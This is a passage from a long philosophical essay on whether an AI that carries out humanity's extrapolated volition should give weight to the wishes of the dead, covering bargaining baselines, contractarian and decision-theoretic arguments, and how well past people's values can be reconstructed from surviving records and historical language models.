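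Extrapolation can't change the fact that the dead won't live with the results. That is a strong objection to giving them a voice in decisions about taxes or schools over the next few decades, though no democracy applies it to individual voters. A woman of 95 with weeks to live can vote on a pension reform that starts in ten years. And if people keep dying at ordinary ages, neither Ana and Ben nor the farmer will live with what happens to distant stars in a million years. On that question, the objection favours people who don't exist yet and gives the living no clear advantage over the dead. The living would have an advantage if the superintelligence let them live long enough to see the stars settled.

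Extrapolation also doesn't answer the complaint about dilution, which is about who is entitled to decide. Dees quotes Jefferson, who in 1813 compared each generation to a separate nation, with no more right to bind the next one than to bind the people of another country. Portugal wouldn't give a Norwegian a vote in its elections because she had studied its problems and reached sensible conclusions. Likewise, learning and reflection might make the farmer wise, but by Jefferson's comparison he would still be a foreigner with no claim to a vote.

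Burke would say the dead are partners, not foreigners, though his partnership may not include the farmer. Dees, who defends the idea of such a partnership without Burke's conservatism, limits it mostly to national societies, and doubts that modern France and ancient Gaul are part of the same society. Even among the living, Burke didn't think partners had a natural right to a share of political power. He thought each society had to settle that by convention.

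## What claim could the dead press in a bargain?

Burke left each society to decide who gets a share of power. If people decided this by bargaining, a dead person would need someone to represent him, and the other bargainers would need a reason to give him anything.

Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing the energy of a distant star with an AI that represents Tomas, the dead dictionary-maker. Tomas's extrapolated volition is to spend the energy on keeping small languages alive, while Ana and Ben want it for other things. All three have equal weight, and each person's satisfaction equals the fraction of the energy that goes to what they want.

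Ana and Ben could take half the star each and ignore Tomas. If that is the disagreement point, the three start from (1/2, 1/2, 0). Tomas then gets nothing, because the Nash solution never leaves anyone worse off than they would be without a deal, and any share for him would have to come out of Ana's or Ben's half.

Now suppose that nobody gets any energy unless all three agree, so they start from (0, 0, 0). The product of their gains is then largest when each gets 1/3. More generally, if Ana and Ben can each secure a share $a$ without Tomas, the three of them split the rest equally, and he gets

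$$\frac{1-2a}{3}$$

If $a$ is 0.4, Tomas gets about 0.07. His wishes and his weight are the same in every case, so the choice of baseline determines what he gets. If Ana and Ben started with half each, even ten times the weight wouldn't help him.

| What happens without a deal | Ana, Ben and Tomas start from | They agree on |
|---|---|---|
| The living take everything | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
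| Nobody gets any energy | 0, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| One of the three, drawn by lot, decides | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| The star stays untouched, as Tomas wished | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

In the last row, Tomas instead wants the stars left wild. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention "doing nothing" as a possible baseline. With that baseline, Tomas would already have everything he wanted, and any use of the star would leave him worse off, so he would have a veto over the living. A designer who treated inaction as neutral would give the same veto to anyone, living or dead, who wanted nothing to change.

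### Mutual advantage and fair arbitration

One way to choose a baseline is to ask what people could get on their own. This suits theories that treat morality as a deal that benefits everyone who joins it. Arrhenius (1999), in *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations*, explains that these theories are appealing because they give people a self-interested reason to be moral. But Ana and Ben gain nothing by dealing with Tomas, who can neither help them nor get in their way.

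Even if Ana and Ben agreed to give him a third, the agreement would be unstable. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, calls a compromise stable if no subgroup can make all its members better off by leaving. Ana and Ben could leave and each raise their share from a third to a half.

The best-known theory of this kind, Gauthier's *Morals by agreement* (1986), requires that nobody start with an advantage gained by making someone else worse off. Gauthier rejects James Buchanan's proposal to start from what people would have if nobody cooperated, and John Harsanyi's proposal to start from what they would have if everyone carried out their threats. Lehning points out in *Right Constraints?* that any unfairness in the starting position is likely to carry through to the result.

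If events after death can harm Tomas, this condition would stop Ana from improving her bargaining position by threatening to burn his manuscript. But taking the star wouldn't make him worse off, because he never had any of it. The condition would protect what the dead left behind without giving them a share of anything new.

An arbitrator would ask what division is fair. A judge dividing an estate among three children doesn't leave the baby out just because the older two could take everything. If Tomas counts as a claimant, an arbitrator might well start all three at zero, since nobody made the star. But an arbitrator who thought that only people who can still use the energy have a claim would divide the star between Ana and Ben, and could call that fair too.

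So neither approach gives the dead a new claim, though a designer who gives infants equal weight has already chosen arbitration over mutual advantage.

### A wish that costs almost nothing

Suppose Tomas wants only enough of the star's energy to preserve his dictionary, a thousandth of the total. If Ana and Ben start with half each, giving him even this would leave at least one of them slightly worse off, so the bargain still gives him nothing. He gets his wish only if it takes nothing from Ana and Ben or if one of them cares about it. If Ana valued keeping the dictionary as much as two thousandths of the star, she would happily give up the whole thousandth from her own half.

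If everyone starts from zero, Tomas gets his dictionary, and Ana and Ben each get 0.4995 of the star. Including him now reduces their combined share by a thousandth of the star rather than a third.

Most people want more than one thing. Suppose the dictionary makes up a fraction $v$ of what Tomas cares about, and he would also like as much of the star as possible for other languages. Ignoring the tiny cost of the dictionary, and starting everyone from zero, Ana and Ben each get

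$$\frac{1}{3(1-v)}$$

of the star, up to a maximum of a half. If the dictionary is a fifth of what Tomas cares about, they get about 0.42 each and he gets the dictionary and 0.17 of the star. Once it reaches a third, he gets the dictionary and none of the star. The formula looks at how much Tomas gains, however little it costs the others, so a cheap favour uses up his claim as fast as an expensive one.

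If the dead mostly wanted things that require few resources, such as an undisturbed grave, a bargain could grant all of these wishes and still leave nearly everything to the living.

But Tomas's representative could object that the archive director had promised to publish the dictionary, so Tomas shouldn't have to give up any of the star for it. If the dictionary is his by right, it belongs in his disagreement point. He then keeps it whether or not they reach a deal, and the three of them divide the star equally. When the dictionary is a third of what he cares about, a third of a star depends on whether it is owed to him or is a concession.

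### If most of the possible dictators are dead

Thomas Cederborg (2023) showed in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that the random-dictator baseline can be dangerous, even though it looks fair because everyone has the same chance of deciding everything. Cederborg imagines a few fanatics who think everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment possible. Under Bostrom's parliamentary model, delegates negotiate as if a lottery would decide the vote, so even a tiny group seems to have some chance of getting its way. To avoid that risk, the heretics' delegates would agree to a lesser punishment, which could still be horrific.

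In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky accepts the objection and gives some numbers. Suppose a good future is worth 1 to an ordinary person, getting nothing is worth 0, and Hell is worth −100. If 1% of people sincerely want everyone else in Hell, and anyone else would give everybody a good future, an ordinary person's baseline is

$$0.99\times 1+0.01\times(-100)=-0.01$$

Getting nothing is better than that, so ordinary people would let the 1% have the entire future in return for being left unharmed. Yudkowsky considers this more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator.

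*Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online invitation to improve Bostrom's model, includes the proposal that delegates shouldn't blackmail each other. Such a ban wouldn't help, because the fanatics really do want to punish heretics and aren't bluffing to get a better deal.

Cederborg's argument also applies to the dead. Only about 7% of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so a lottery that included everyone would pick a dead person about 93% of the time. The disagreement point of the living would depend mostly on what dead people would do with absolute power. The living would lose little if nearly all of the dead would ask for their graves to be left alone and let the living decide the rest, but they would start from almost nothing if each dead person wanted everything for their own people or god.

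The share of people who want to hurt others matters even more. With Yudkowsky's numbers, an ordinary person's baseline falls below zero once such people make up more than about 0.99% of those in the lottery. Suppose they are 0.1% of the living and 1.1% of the dead. If only the living are in the lottery, an ordinary living person's baseline is about 0.9. Adding the dead raises the share of such people to about 1.03% and lowers the baseline to about −0.04. If such people were rarer among the dead than among the living, adding the dead would make the lottery safer.

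The danger depends on how many people would still want to hurt others after learning and reflection, which nobody knows. Whatever the number, the danger falls mostly on the living. A superintelligence acting on a dead dictator's wishes could torture living people, but if death is the end, it could not make a dead person feel anything, whatever a living dictator wanted.

Cederborg proposes that the AI should ignore a preference about a person unless it expresses concern for that person's well-being or the person would approve of the AI taking it into account. This would stop the fanatics and also cancel many old wishes about how other people should live. A dead patriarch's wish that his descendants marry within the clan would count only if they approved. But if he sincerely believed such marriages would be good for them, he could claim that his wish expressed concern for their well-being,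 and the AI would have to decide whether it did.

Other repairs also have problems. According to Cederborg's later post, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, requiring every action to leave nobody worse off would rule out everything, including inaction, because in a large enough group someone always objects. Including the dead would only increase the number of objectors. Removing the lottery would let any united majority do whatever it wanted to everyone else, and the living would be a small minority if everyone who had ever lived had a vote.

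### Honouring the dead so that others will honour us

The living might have a selfish reason to honour the dead if their successors would then honour them. Austin Chen's 2022 essay *What We Owe the Past* makes this argument about a single life. At 17, Chen was confirmed as a Catholic and promised to go to mass every Sunday. At 27, his feelings about the Church were more complicated, but he still went at least 95% of the time, partly because he wanted his 37-year-old self to take his current commitments seriously, including a pledge to give to charity. He thinks people should look for similarly undemanding ways to honour the dead, such as visiting their graves or supporting their children.

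One reader answered that we owe the past nothing, because our former selves can inform our decisions without binding us. Another pointed out that Chen's two cases differ. When you change your mind, you have in effect already persuaded your younger self, but a society's values can change simply because the people who held the old ones died. So Chen's promise is a poor guide to what we owe the dead, who may never have agreed to release us.

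Gauthier thought that cooperation could link generations that never meet, because each generation overlaps with the next. In Arrhenius's example, you want your daughter to look after you in old age. She will one day need your nephew, who isn't born yet, to look after her, and he will do so only if he has £10,000. If you don't set the money aside for him, she will save it herself instead of spending her time and money on you. So you have a reason to provide for him, even though you may never meet him.

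Joseph Heath built a more formal model of this chain, which Arrhenius simplifies. Four generations are alive at a time, and each person lives through four periods, earning 3 in each if nobody cooperates. If everyone except the oldest cooperates, a person earns 6 in each of the first three periods and 9 in the last, for a total of 27. Someone who refuses to cooperate in their first period earns 7, but the others then stop cooperating, so that person earns only 3 in each remaining period, for a total of 16. The prospect of this loss is enough to keep everyone but the oldest cooperating.

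The threat works only while there is future cooperation to lose. If everyone knows that cooperation will become worthless in the fifth period, nobody has a reason to cooperate in the fourth. That removes the reason to cooperate in the third, and so on back to the beginning, leaving each person with 12. Heath saw this as a reason for early generations not to ruin things for later ones.

The same logic weakens the dead's claim. Suppose the people who build a superintelligence have it carry out their wishes for ever and look after them for as long as they live. The builders then need nothing from their successors, who can't punish them by ignoring their wishes, so they have no selfish reason to honour their predecessors. If the builders' parents foresee this, they can't expect anything in return for honouring their own parents, and cooperation between generations may unravel all the way back.

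Arrhenius doubts that such reasoning is reliable. When a teacher announces a surprise exam for next week, the pupils reason that it can't be on Friday, because by then they would expect it, so it can't be on Thursday either, and so on until they have ruled out every day. They are then surprised when the teacher gives the exam. Rusch and Albert showed that a similar process can destroy cooperation based on reputation, but only if people follow strategies that count down to the last round. People in the Bronze Age couldn't have followed such strategies, because they couldn't have known how many generations were left before superintelligence.

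So the custom could have lasted for thousands of years. If a generation loses 1 unit of value by honouring the dead and gains 3 by having its own wishes honoured, the exchange is worthwhile as long as the chance that its successors will honour it in return is more than one in three. But once the builders have secured their own wishes, the exchange gives them no reason to honour the dead, because they no longer need their successors' goodwill. This is true even if every generation before them kept the custom.

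The builders could keep the chain going by leaving the AI's goals open to revision, as Yudkowsky intended. Later generations could then drop the builders' wishes, so the builders would have a reason to set a good example. They would also have to accept the risk that their successors would drop those wishes anyway.

Cormack (2019), in *Contractualism and Intergenerational Justice*, bases a similar exchange on fairness. Earlier generations save for later ones, and in return, later generations respect the projects of the dead. Suppose a curator spends her life collecting objects made from a rare metal. Later people shouldn't melt them down just for money, but they could if the metal would save millions of lives. Cormack thinks later generations can enforce the deal by ignoring the wishes of people who left them too little, though this might end the whole arrangement.

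An argument from fairness can still hold after superintelligence arrives. If you hire a gardener and he dies before you pay him, you still owe his family the money, even if you never need another gardener. The builders of a superintelligence would likewise have benefited from what earlier people saved. How much they owe in return is less clear, because those benefits are so different in kind from the wishes of the dead. Janna Thompson tried to include interests that outlast a person's life in such a theory, but gave up because she found them too diffuse.

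### Trading with people who have already acted

One of Chen's readers thought timeless decision theory gave a straightforward reason to honour the dead, because past people were more likely to take our preferences into account if they expected us to honour theirs. Under this theory and its successor, updateless decision theory, you choose as if you were also deciding what other people predict about you, provided they predict it by modelling your reasoning.

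The thought experiment Parfit's hitchhiker shows how this could work. You are stranded in the desert, and a driver who is very good at reading people will take you to town only if he predicts that you will pay him when you get there. By then, paying gets you nothing more, but he leaves people behind if he can see that they would reason that way. An updateless agent pays because it follows the policy it would have chosen before it knew whether he would stop. If the dead are like the driver, we have already benefited from what they did and ought to give their values weight in return.

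The comparison works only if the dead helped us because they predicted we would honour them. The farmer probably improved his fields for children he knew, and would have done so anyway. He expected grain on his grave because everyone in his village honoured the dead. He couldn't have known how the designers of a superintelligence would reason 3,500 years later, so his expectations would have been the same whether or not they honoured him.

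The comparison better suits someone who sets up a foundation. Another of Chen's readers pointed out that people have more reason to earn and invest if they expect others to respect their wills, and suggested that respect for our ancestors' values might similarly encourage people to have children and plan further ahead. But someone replied that this isn't really a trade with the past, because it works only if our children are watching how we treat our elders. Like other practical reasons for carrying out wills, this argument gives little support to the claim of someone who died as long ago as the farmer.

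A different argument comes from evidential decision theory, which treats an agent's choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose. Two AIs with identical code will make the same choice even if they can't communicate, so when one cooperates, it can infer that the other does too. Treutlein applies this idea to civilisations too far apart to affect each other. If they reason alike and want different things, each can benefit by giving some weight to what the others want.

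Whether such a compromise is worthwhile depends on how likely you think it is that there are suitable partners. In a simplified version of Treutlein's condition, there are two groups with different values, and $q$ is the chance that any other agent belongs to the group you hope to trade with. If $G$ is what you gain when that group compromises, and $L$ is what you lose when people who share your values compromise too, the deal is worthwhile when

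$$q\,G>(1-q)\,L$$

If you think only one agent in ten is a suitable partner, the gain has to be more than nine times the loss. In one of Treutlein's examples, the benefits of trade are roughly proportional to the square of the probability that an agent is a suitable partner, so halving that probability leaves about a quarter of the benefits. In another, where extra resources lose their value faster, the benefits shrink more slowly.

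Bargaining with people in the past is difficult even if they reasoned as we do. We have already inherited the farmer's crops and know roughly what his generation left us, so honouring him would give us almost no new evidence about how well he treated us. Evidential decision theory therefore gives us little reason to honour him. Updateless decision theory avoids this problem because under it we choose a policy without using what we have since learned.

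It is also doubtful that many people in the past reasoned this way. Some Calvinists took their own good conduct as evidence that God had already chosen to save them, which resembles evidential reasoning, but they weren't trying to make a deal with their descendants. An AI could teach the farmer decision theory while extrapolating his volition, and he might then become an excellent trading partner. But the farmer decided what to leave us without having learned any decision theory, and he didn't base that decision on such a trade.

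### Choosing without knowing when you live

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls asked which principles people would choose from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own class, talents or generation. *Environmental Ethics* quotes his requirement that they choose principles they can accept "whatever generation they turn out to belong to".

Rawls was looking for principles that each generation could live by in its own time, including rules about how much to save. Someone who imagines being the farmer therefore has to ask what the farmer owes others and what they owe him while he is alive. Whether the living owe him anything now is a further question, so the dead aren't automatically included just because you could turn out to be the farmer.

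Rawls puts only one generation behind his veil of ignorance, rather than everyone who ever lives, and its members don't know which generation they belong to. *Justice and Future Generations* calls this limit somewhat arbitrary, because it would be simpler still to imagine one person choosing behind the veil. The limit also gives the members no reason to save for anyone else if they care only about themselves, because they know that earlier generations have already saved or failed to save. Rawls later required them to choose a rule that they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

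The equivalent for the dead would be a rule about honouring one's predecessors that you would want all later generations to follow. Suppose again that each generation loses 1 by following the rule and gains 3 when its successors follow it. Every generation except the last gains overall, and the last loses only 1. Someone who didn't know their place in history could reasonably agree to this rule.

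Rawls's people would be less likely to agree to share everything equally with the dead. If all generations were the same size, nine-tenths of what the tenth generation produced would go to carrying out its predecessors' wishes. The later people lived, the less they would have left, and Rawls's people want to protect themselves in case they end up in the worst position. They would probably choose a modest duty towards the dead. That argument doesn't apply directly to the stars, because no generation produced them.

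Other parts of Rawls's theory fit the dead badly. The people in his theory choose principles for distributing things that almost everyone needs, such as income, freedom and opportunity, and the dead can't use any of these. Cormack answers that the list also includes the conditions for self-respect. The curator needed to believe that her life's work was worthwhile, which she might have doubted if she had expected her successors to destroy it. But she needed that confidence while she was alive. Keeping her collection safe now can't add to it, though it can reassure living curators about their own work.

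Someone still has to decide who is party to the agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes the parties as representatives of the members of an ongoing society. Tomas was a member of ours until recently, but it is hard to count the farmer as one. Arrhenius and Andersson, in *Constructivist Contractualism and Future Generations*, point out that theories like Rawls's rely on beliefs that "we" all share, so the principles depend on who "we" are. If "we" included everyone back to the Bronze Age, we might share few beliefs about religion or the family.

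Only the living and people not yet born can still feel the effects of what the living decide. If the experience requirement is right, someone behind the veil can therefore ignore the possibility of already being dead, and including the dead would make no difference to the principles they chose. But if people do have posthumous interests, leaving out the dead would hide some of what is at stake. We can't use the veil to decide whether people have such interests.

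If the dead have something to lose, that helps set priorities. Someone who might turn out to be either Tomas or a child born after the AI takes over would first want to make sure the child didn't starve or suffer. Once the child was safe, they would want the AI to use a thousandth of a star to keep the dictionary, in case they turned out to be Tomas.

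## Can the wishes of the dead be reconstructed from what survives?

Reconstruction means inferring a dead person's values from surviving records and knowledge of their time. How far it can go depends on what evidence of the person survives. An AI that kept Tomas's dictionary safe would know what he wanted for it, because he left a manuscript and told the archive director what it was for. It would know less about what he hoped would be done with the stars, and next to nothing about what the farmer wanted.

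### From a frozen brain to an unmarked grave

| What remains | Example | How an AI could infer the person's values |
|---|---|---|
| A preserved brain | Ines, if a team froze her in time | Read the brain's structure and model the mind it supported |
| A large digital trace | Tomas, if he kept twenty years of emails, searches and photos | Fit a model of one man to thousands of things he said and did |
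| Letters or books | Cicero | Interpret what he wrote, allowing for his readers and motives |
| A line in a register | A weaver's widow buried in 1640 | Start from what other records show about widows in her parish |
| Only a place and a period | The farmer who died in about 1500 BC | Estimate what people there usually wanted |

A preserved brain is the only item in the table that produced the person's wishes rather than resulting from them. But nobody yet knows whether freezing preserves the structures that hold memories and values, and cryonics teams have frozen only a few hundred people.

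Given a large digital trace, an AI could check its own work by building a model of Tomas from most of his emails, predicting the rest, and seeing how often it was right. Much of the trace would also be candid, since few people type searches to impress later generations. Letters are thinner evidence, and people write them with a reader in mind, as Cicero did when he told his friend Atticus things about Caesar that he would never have told Caesar.

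A line in a register mostly places someone in a group. The widow's entry might give her name, her husband's trade and the date of her burial, and the AI would have to fill in the rest from other people's lives. Wills are an exception, because people wrote them to control what happened after their death, though people who owned little seldom made them. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth's *History LLMs* describes a project by Cummins and Noble that uses language models to extract religious language from British wills written between 1300 and 1850. The project aims to measure how much sincere faith, as opposed to nominal faith, changed over that period.

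Archaeologists might find grain in the graves of the farmer's village and conclude that the villagers fed their dead. But they couldn't tell from the grain whether the farmer believed that the dead were hungry or simply did what his neighbours did.

### How separate people become copies of one average

When evidence about one person is weak, statisticians pull their estimate towards the average for the person's group. They call this shrinkage, and its simplest form is

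$$\text{estimate}=r\times\text{individual evidence}+(1-r)\times\text{group average}$$

Here $r$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how reliable the individual evidence is. (It has nothing to do with the $r$ that stood for the gap left after reflection.) If $V$ is the variance of people's real views within the group, and $E$ is the variance of the errors in the evidence about one of them, then

$$r=\frac{V}{V+E}$$

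Suppose again that views run from 0 (family duty always comes first) to 1 (personal freedom always comes first). The average view in one village was 0.2. The evidence suggests that the view of a daughter who ran away from home was 0.8 and her brother's was 0.1.

| $r$ | Estimate for the daughter | Estimate for her brother |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
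| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

When $r$ is zero, the estimates for the two villagers are identical. Across a whole village, the spread of the estimates is $\sqrt{r}$ times the true spread, so when $r$ is 0.25, people look half as different as they were.

A low $r$ does little harm if the villagers really were nearly alike, because $V$ is then small and treating them as copies loses little. But if they differed a great deal and left almost no evidence, $E$ is very large and treating them as copies hides real disagreements. An archaeologist looking at their graves might be unable to tell which was true.

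Shrinkage is a sensible way to guess what one person thought, but an AI can misrepresent a group if it adds up those guesses as if they were people's actual views. Suppose 700 of a village's 1,000 inhabitants wanted to keep the shrine and 300 wanted it gone. If the AI assigns every villager the most likely view, it will count 1,000 supporters and no opponents. CEV gives more weight to agreement, so the village would gain influence from a unanimity that never existed. In a Nash bargain, the 300 opponents' weight would go to the supporters.

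The AI could avoid this by treating each villager as having a 70% chance of wanting the shrine and a 30% chance of wanting it gone. It would then get the totals right without knowing which villagers wanted which. This fits Yudkowsky's plan, in which the AI extrapolates a range of possibilities instead of a single answer, and leaves a question pending if the uncertainty is too great. But the AI would still need evidence that 30% of the villagers wanted the shrine gone.

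### Tests on people who can still answer

Researchers can't ask the dead whether a reconstruction is right, but they can test similar methods on the living. When a patient can't speak, for example, doctors ask a relative what the patient would want. A 2006 review led by David Shalowitz combined 16 studies in which patients and their surrogates answered the same questions about hypothetical illnesses. The surrogates predicted the patients' choices correctly 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them for the role or had talked to them about treatment beforehand.

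*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, later revised using newer models) is the best-known test of AI reconstruction. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for roughly two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys and played games for real money, and did both again two weeks later. The researchers gave a language model different amounts of information about each person, withholding the answers it had to predict, and asked it to answer as that person would.

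The study became famous for a figure of 85%. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) explains that the simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own answers two weeks later. This is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing the most common answer to each question, which ignores the individual completely, would score 75% on the same measure. In the revised study, that guess was right 59.3% of the time, and people repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time.

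A more informative measure is how much of the gap between those two figures each kind of information covers. The right-hand column below shows this share, calculated from the study's percentages.

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer | 59.3% | 0% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 5% |
| A fifth of the interview | 67.1% | 39% |
| The whole interview | 69.4% | 50% |
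| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Demographic details, which are roughly what a good register provides, added almost nothing to a prediction based on the group's most common answer, so $r$ was close to zero. Simulations built from these details agreed with a simulation given no personal details 75% of the time, but with the actual person only 61% of the time.

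The result for a fifth of the interview, about 1,300 words or a few long letters, is more encouraging. But the interviewer had asked about a wide range of subjects, and even the full transcripts stated the answer to only about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it in another four in ten. Cicero's letters might show what he thought about the Roman Senate but give no clue to what he would think about copying minds.

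The model was worse at predicting choices in the games. With both the interview and the survey answers, its predictions were off by 0.29 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again. The simulated players were more calculating about making money than the real ones. This failure matters because an AI that extrapolates volitions needs to know what people would choose, though games for small sums may not reveal much about anyone's deepest values.

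Other researchers have had less success with individuals. In 2025, Tianyi Peng and colleagues ran 19 studies comparing people with "digital twins", models built from each person's earlier answers to a long list of questions. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's averaged only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than the people's did. Park and colleagues also found too little variation. When their model had only demographic details, its answers varied 70% as much as the real ones, and with interviews and surveys this rose to 87%. The simulated people's attitudes were also more strongly correlated with one another. The average correlation was 0.12 among the real participants, 0.36 in the demographic simulations and 0.21 in the richer ones. If an AI reconstructed a village this way, the villagers would seem more neatly divided into camps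 than they really were.

All these tests are easier than finding someone's extrapolated volition. A survey question has a few possible answers, and random guessing was right 35% of the time. Researchers can also check a prediction against the participant's actual answer, which is impossible when predicting what Tomas would want after a century of reflection. The survey asked about familiar subjects, such as politics, religion and family. Tomas may never have had a view on copying minds, so the AI would have to predict how he would form one. If his conclusion depended on five separate judgements and the AI had a 90% chance of predicting each correctly, it would get all five right only 59% of the time.

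The participants also belonged to a society that the model's training data covered extensively. The highest score in the study, 75.2%, came from a model that could learn from other participants' answers to the same questions, and nobody can collect such answers from the farmer's village.

### Whose records survive

Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2022), in *Forgotten Books*, estimated how much medieval literature has disappeared by borrowing a method from ecology. Ecologists estimate how many species they have missed from how often they saw the rare ones. The University of Antwerp's *How much medieval literature did we lose?* explains that the team treated each literary work as a species and each surviving manuscript as a sighting. If many works survive in a single copy, many others have probably survived in none. In a standard version of the method, which their co-author Anne Chao devised,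 the number of lost works is at least about

$$\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

where $f_1$ is the number of works that survive in one copy and $f_2$ the number that survive in two. If 100 works had one copy and 50 had two, at least about 100 more would be missing.

The team had 3,648 documents, which its model implied were about 9% of an original total of more than 40,000, according to Scientific American's *How Much Medieval Literature Has Been Lost?*. A smaller share of the stories has been lost, nearly a third according to Hyperallergic's *Over 90% of Medieval Manuscripts Have Been Lost, Study Says*, because many works existed in several copies. Survival also differed greatly among the six language areas in the study. The method can estimate how many stories are missing, but it can't recover their text. Similarly, demographers can estimate how many people lived in the Bronze Age, but they can't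 learn from those estimates what any of those people wanted.

The stories that survive are ones somebody thought worth writing down, and most people left no writing at all. By common estimates, only about one adult in eight could read and write in 1820, and in most earlier societies the share was probably lower. This skews estimates of a whole society's values as well as limiting the evidence about individuals. Suppose a tenth of a society could write, and that on a scale from family duty to personal freedom the writers averaged 0.6 and everyone else averaged 0.2. The society's true average would be 0.24, but an AI that relied on its books would estimate 0.6, and reading more of them would only make the AI more confident in that error.

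Court records, folk songs and complaints about disobedient servants can correct some of this, because they contain traces of people who didn't write. Some evidence also remains unread. *AI Model for Ancient Papyri* (languagehat, 2026) quotes the papyrologist Anna Dolganov as saying that a million Greek papyri have never been read. Her team at the Austrian Academy of Sciences is developing a language model to search such texts and restore damaged ones.

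A reader of that post warned that editors must distinguish what they can see on a papyrus from what they have restored by conjecture. This warning applies even more strongly to reconstructing wishes, because a language model fills a gap with whatever people usually wrote. If an AI then treated the restored sentence as evidence of what this particular woman thought, it would be counting the group average a second time and attributing it to her.

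### Models trained on old books

In the last few years, researchers have begun to build language models that imitate the writing of past periods. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made 18 of them for *ProgressGym*, two for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. They wanted to teach AI how moral views change, so that it wouldn't lock in those of the present. They measured each model's values with 5,104 questions, grouped into 19 dimensions. But they started from Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text, and trained it further on old documents, nearly all in English. The resulting models could therefore retain a modern outlook.

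Later projects train models from scratch on old text alone. Göttlich and colleagues built Ranke-4B, a family of models that, according to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), were trained on 80 billion tokens, or fragments of text, with cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946. *Wieszcz-XIX* itself presents models for Polish from before 1918. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained Talkie, the largest such model when it came out, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). Two months later, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues released TypewriterLM (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026).

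Luo and colleagues used 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 to test whether such models' knowledge stops at their cutoff dates. The probability each model assigned to an event's description fell around that model's cutoff, as it should. They also asked the models to explain events and date them. TypewriterLM got both right for at most 6.2% of the events before its cutoff, and Talkie for 34.5%. The models showed almost no knowledge of later events, though Talkie had learned some details of the Second World War, and TypewriterLM could describe the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918.

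Leaked facts do little damage to reconstruction, because extrapolation would teach the dead about the Second World War anyway. Leaked values are more serious. If the model of a Victorian had absorbed present-day attitudes, her extrapolated volition would resemble ours from the start, and counting her would seem to make no difference. Luo and colleagues say that this kind of leak is hard to detect. Modern values can also enter late in training. Levine and colleagues used a modern AI to judge Talkie's answers, and admit that this inevitably made Talkie's behaviour less true to its period. After this process, an earlier version answered in lists, like a web page.

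*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models can write as someone from the years 1831 to 1930 would have. Its 866 questions are drawn from 187 texts of the period. One asks how an Indian nationalist historian of 1922 would have judged Macaulay's part in bringing Western education to India. For the hardest questions, an AI judge compared each answer with genuine passages and with imitations, on a scale that gives genuine passages an average of 90. The best model scored 71.7. Talkie, a model trained only on old text, scored 32.9, so knowledge of later history seems to help a model describe the past.

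The scores of OpenAI's models rose from 26 in 2024 to 71.7 in 2026, and Underwood and colleagues see no sign of an insurmountable obstacle. The remaining mistakes tend towards caricature, with too many thees and thous, and women who are more pious than real Victorian women were. This is the opposite of the danger from leaked values, because an AI that exaggerated how different the dead were would also exaggerate how much counting them changes the outcome.

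Even a perfect score would show only that a model can write like a type of author. In *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, Thierry Poibeau argues that these systems capture the structure of surviving archives, not past minds or populations. Poibeau adds that claims about texts, public discussion and whole populations need different kinds of support. The historian Benjamin Breen, in Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, likens using such a model to talking with a simulated collective rather than a single person. That collective is a select group. Books from Harvard's library make up 97.7% of TypewriterLM's training text, while the records of London's Old Bailey court, where servants and thieves gave evidence, make up 0.07%. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) adds that digitisation and machine transcription errors can worsen the archives' bias.

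### What a superintelligence couldn't get back

Most of these are faults of present models, and a superintelligence might have none of them. It could read every papyrus, correct every misdated document, and notice patterns that no historian has seen. Levine and colleagues expect to collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, several times what Talkie used. A superintelligence could also find new kinds of evidence in old DNA, worn bones, or the residue inside a pot.

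Lost information sets a limit that better reasoning can't remove. Suppose there are two hypotheses about the farmer. On hypothesis A he wanted the shrine kept for the god's sake, and on hypothesis B for his father's. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after looking at the evidence:

$$\frac{P(A\mid\text{traces})}{P(B\mid\text{traces})}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(\text{traces}\mid A)}{P(\text{traces}\mid B)}$$

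If both men would have left the same heap of stones, the last fraction is 1, and finding the heap doesn't change the odds. A more intelligent AI could start from more accurate odds because it would understand people like the farmer better. That would improve its estimate of the group average, but it would still know nothing more about the farmer himself.

Some trace of the farmer's thoughts may still exist, since physicists generally think that the laws of nature never completely destroy information. But the light that left his village is now about 3,500 light years away, where no ship can catch up with it, and the heat of his body mixed with the air long ago. Luo and colleagues call historical texts finite and non-renewable, and for most of the dead, no texts were left by the time anyone began collecting them.

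This limit applies less to people who die from now on. Someone who wants an AI to take her wishes into account can record long interviews about what she values and why, and a preserved brain might keep more. She would still have to trust somebody to look after the files.

### A simulation that might be someone

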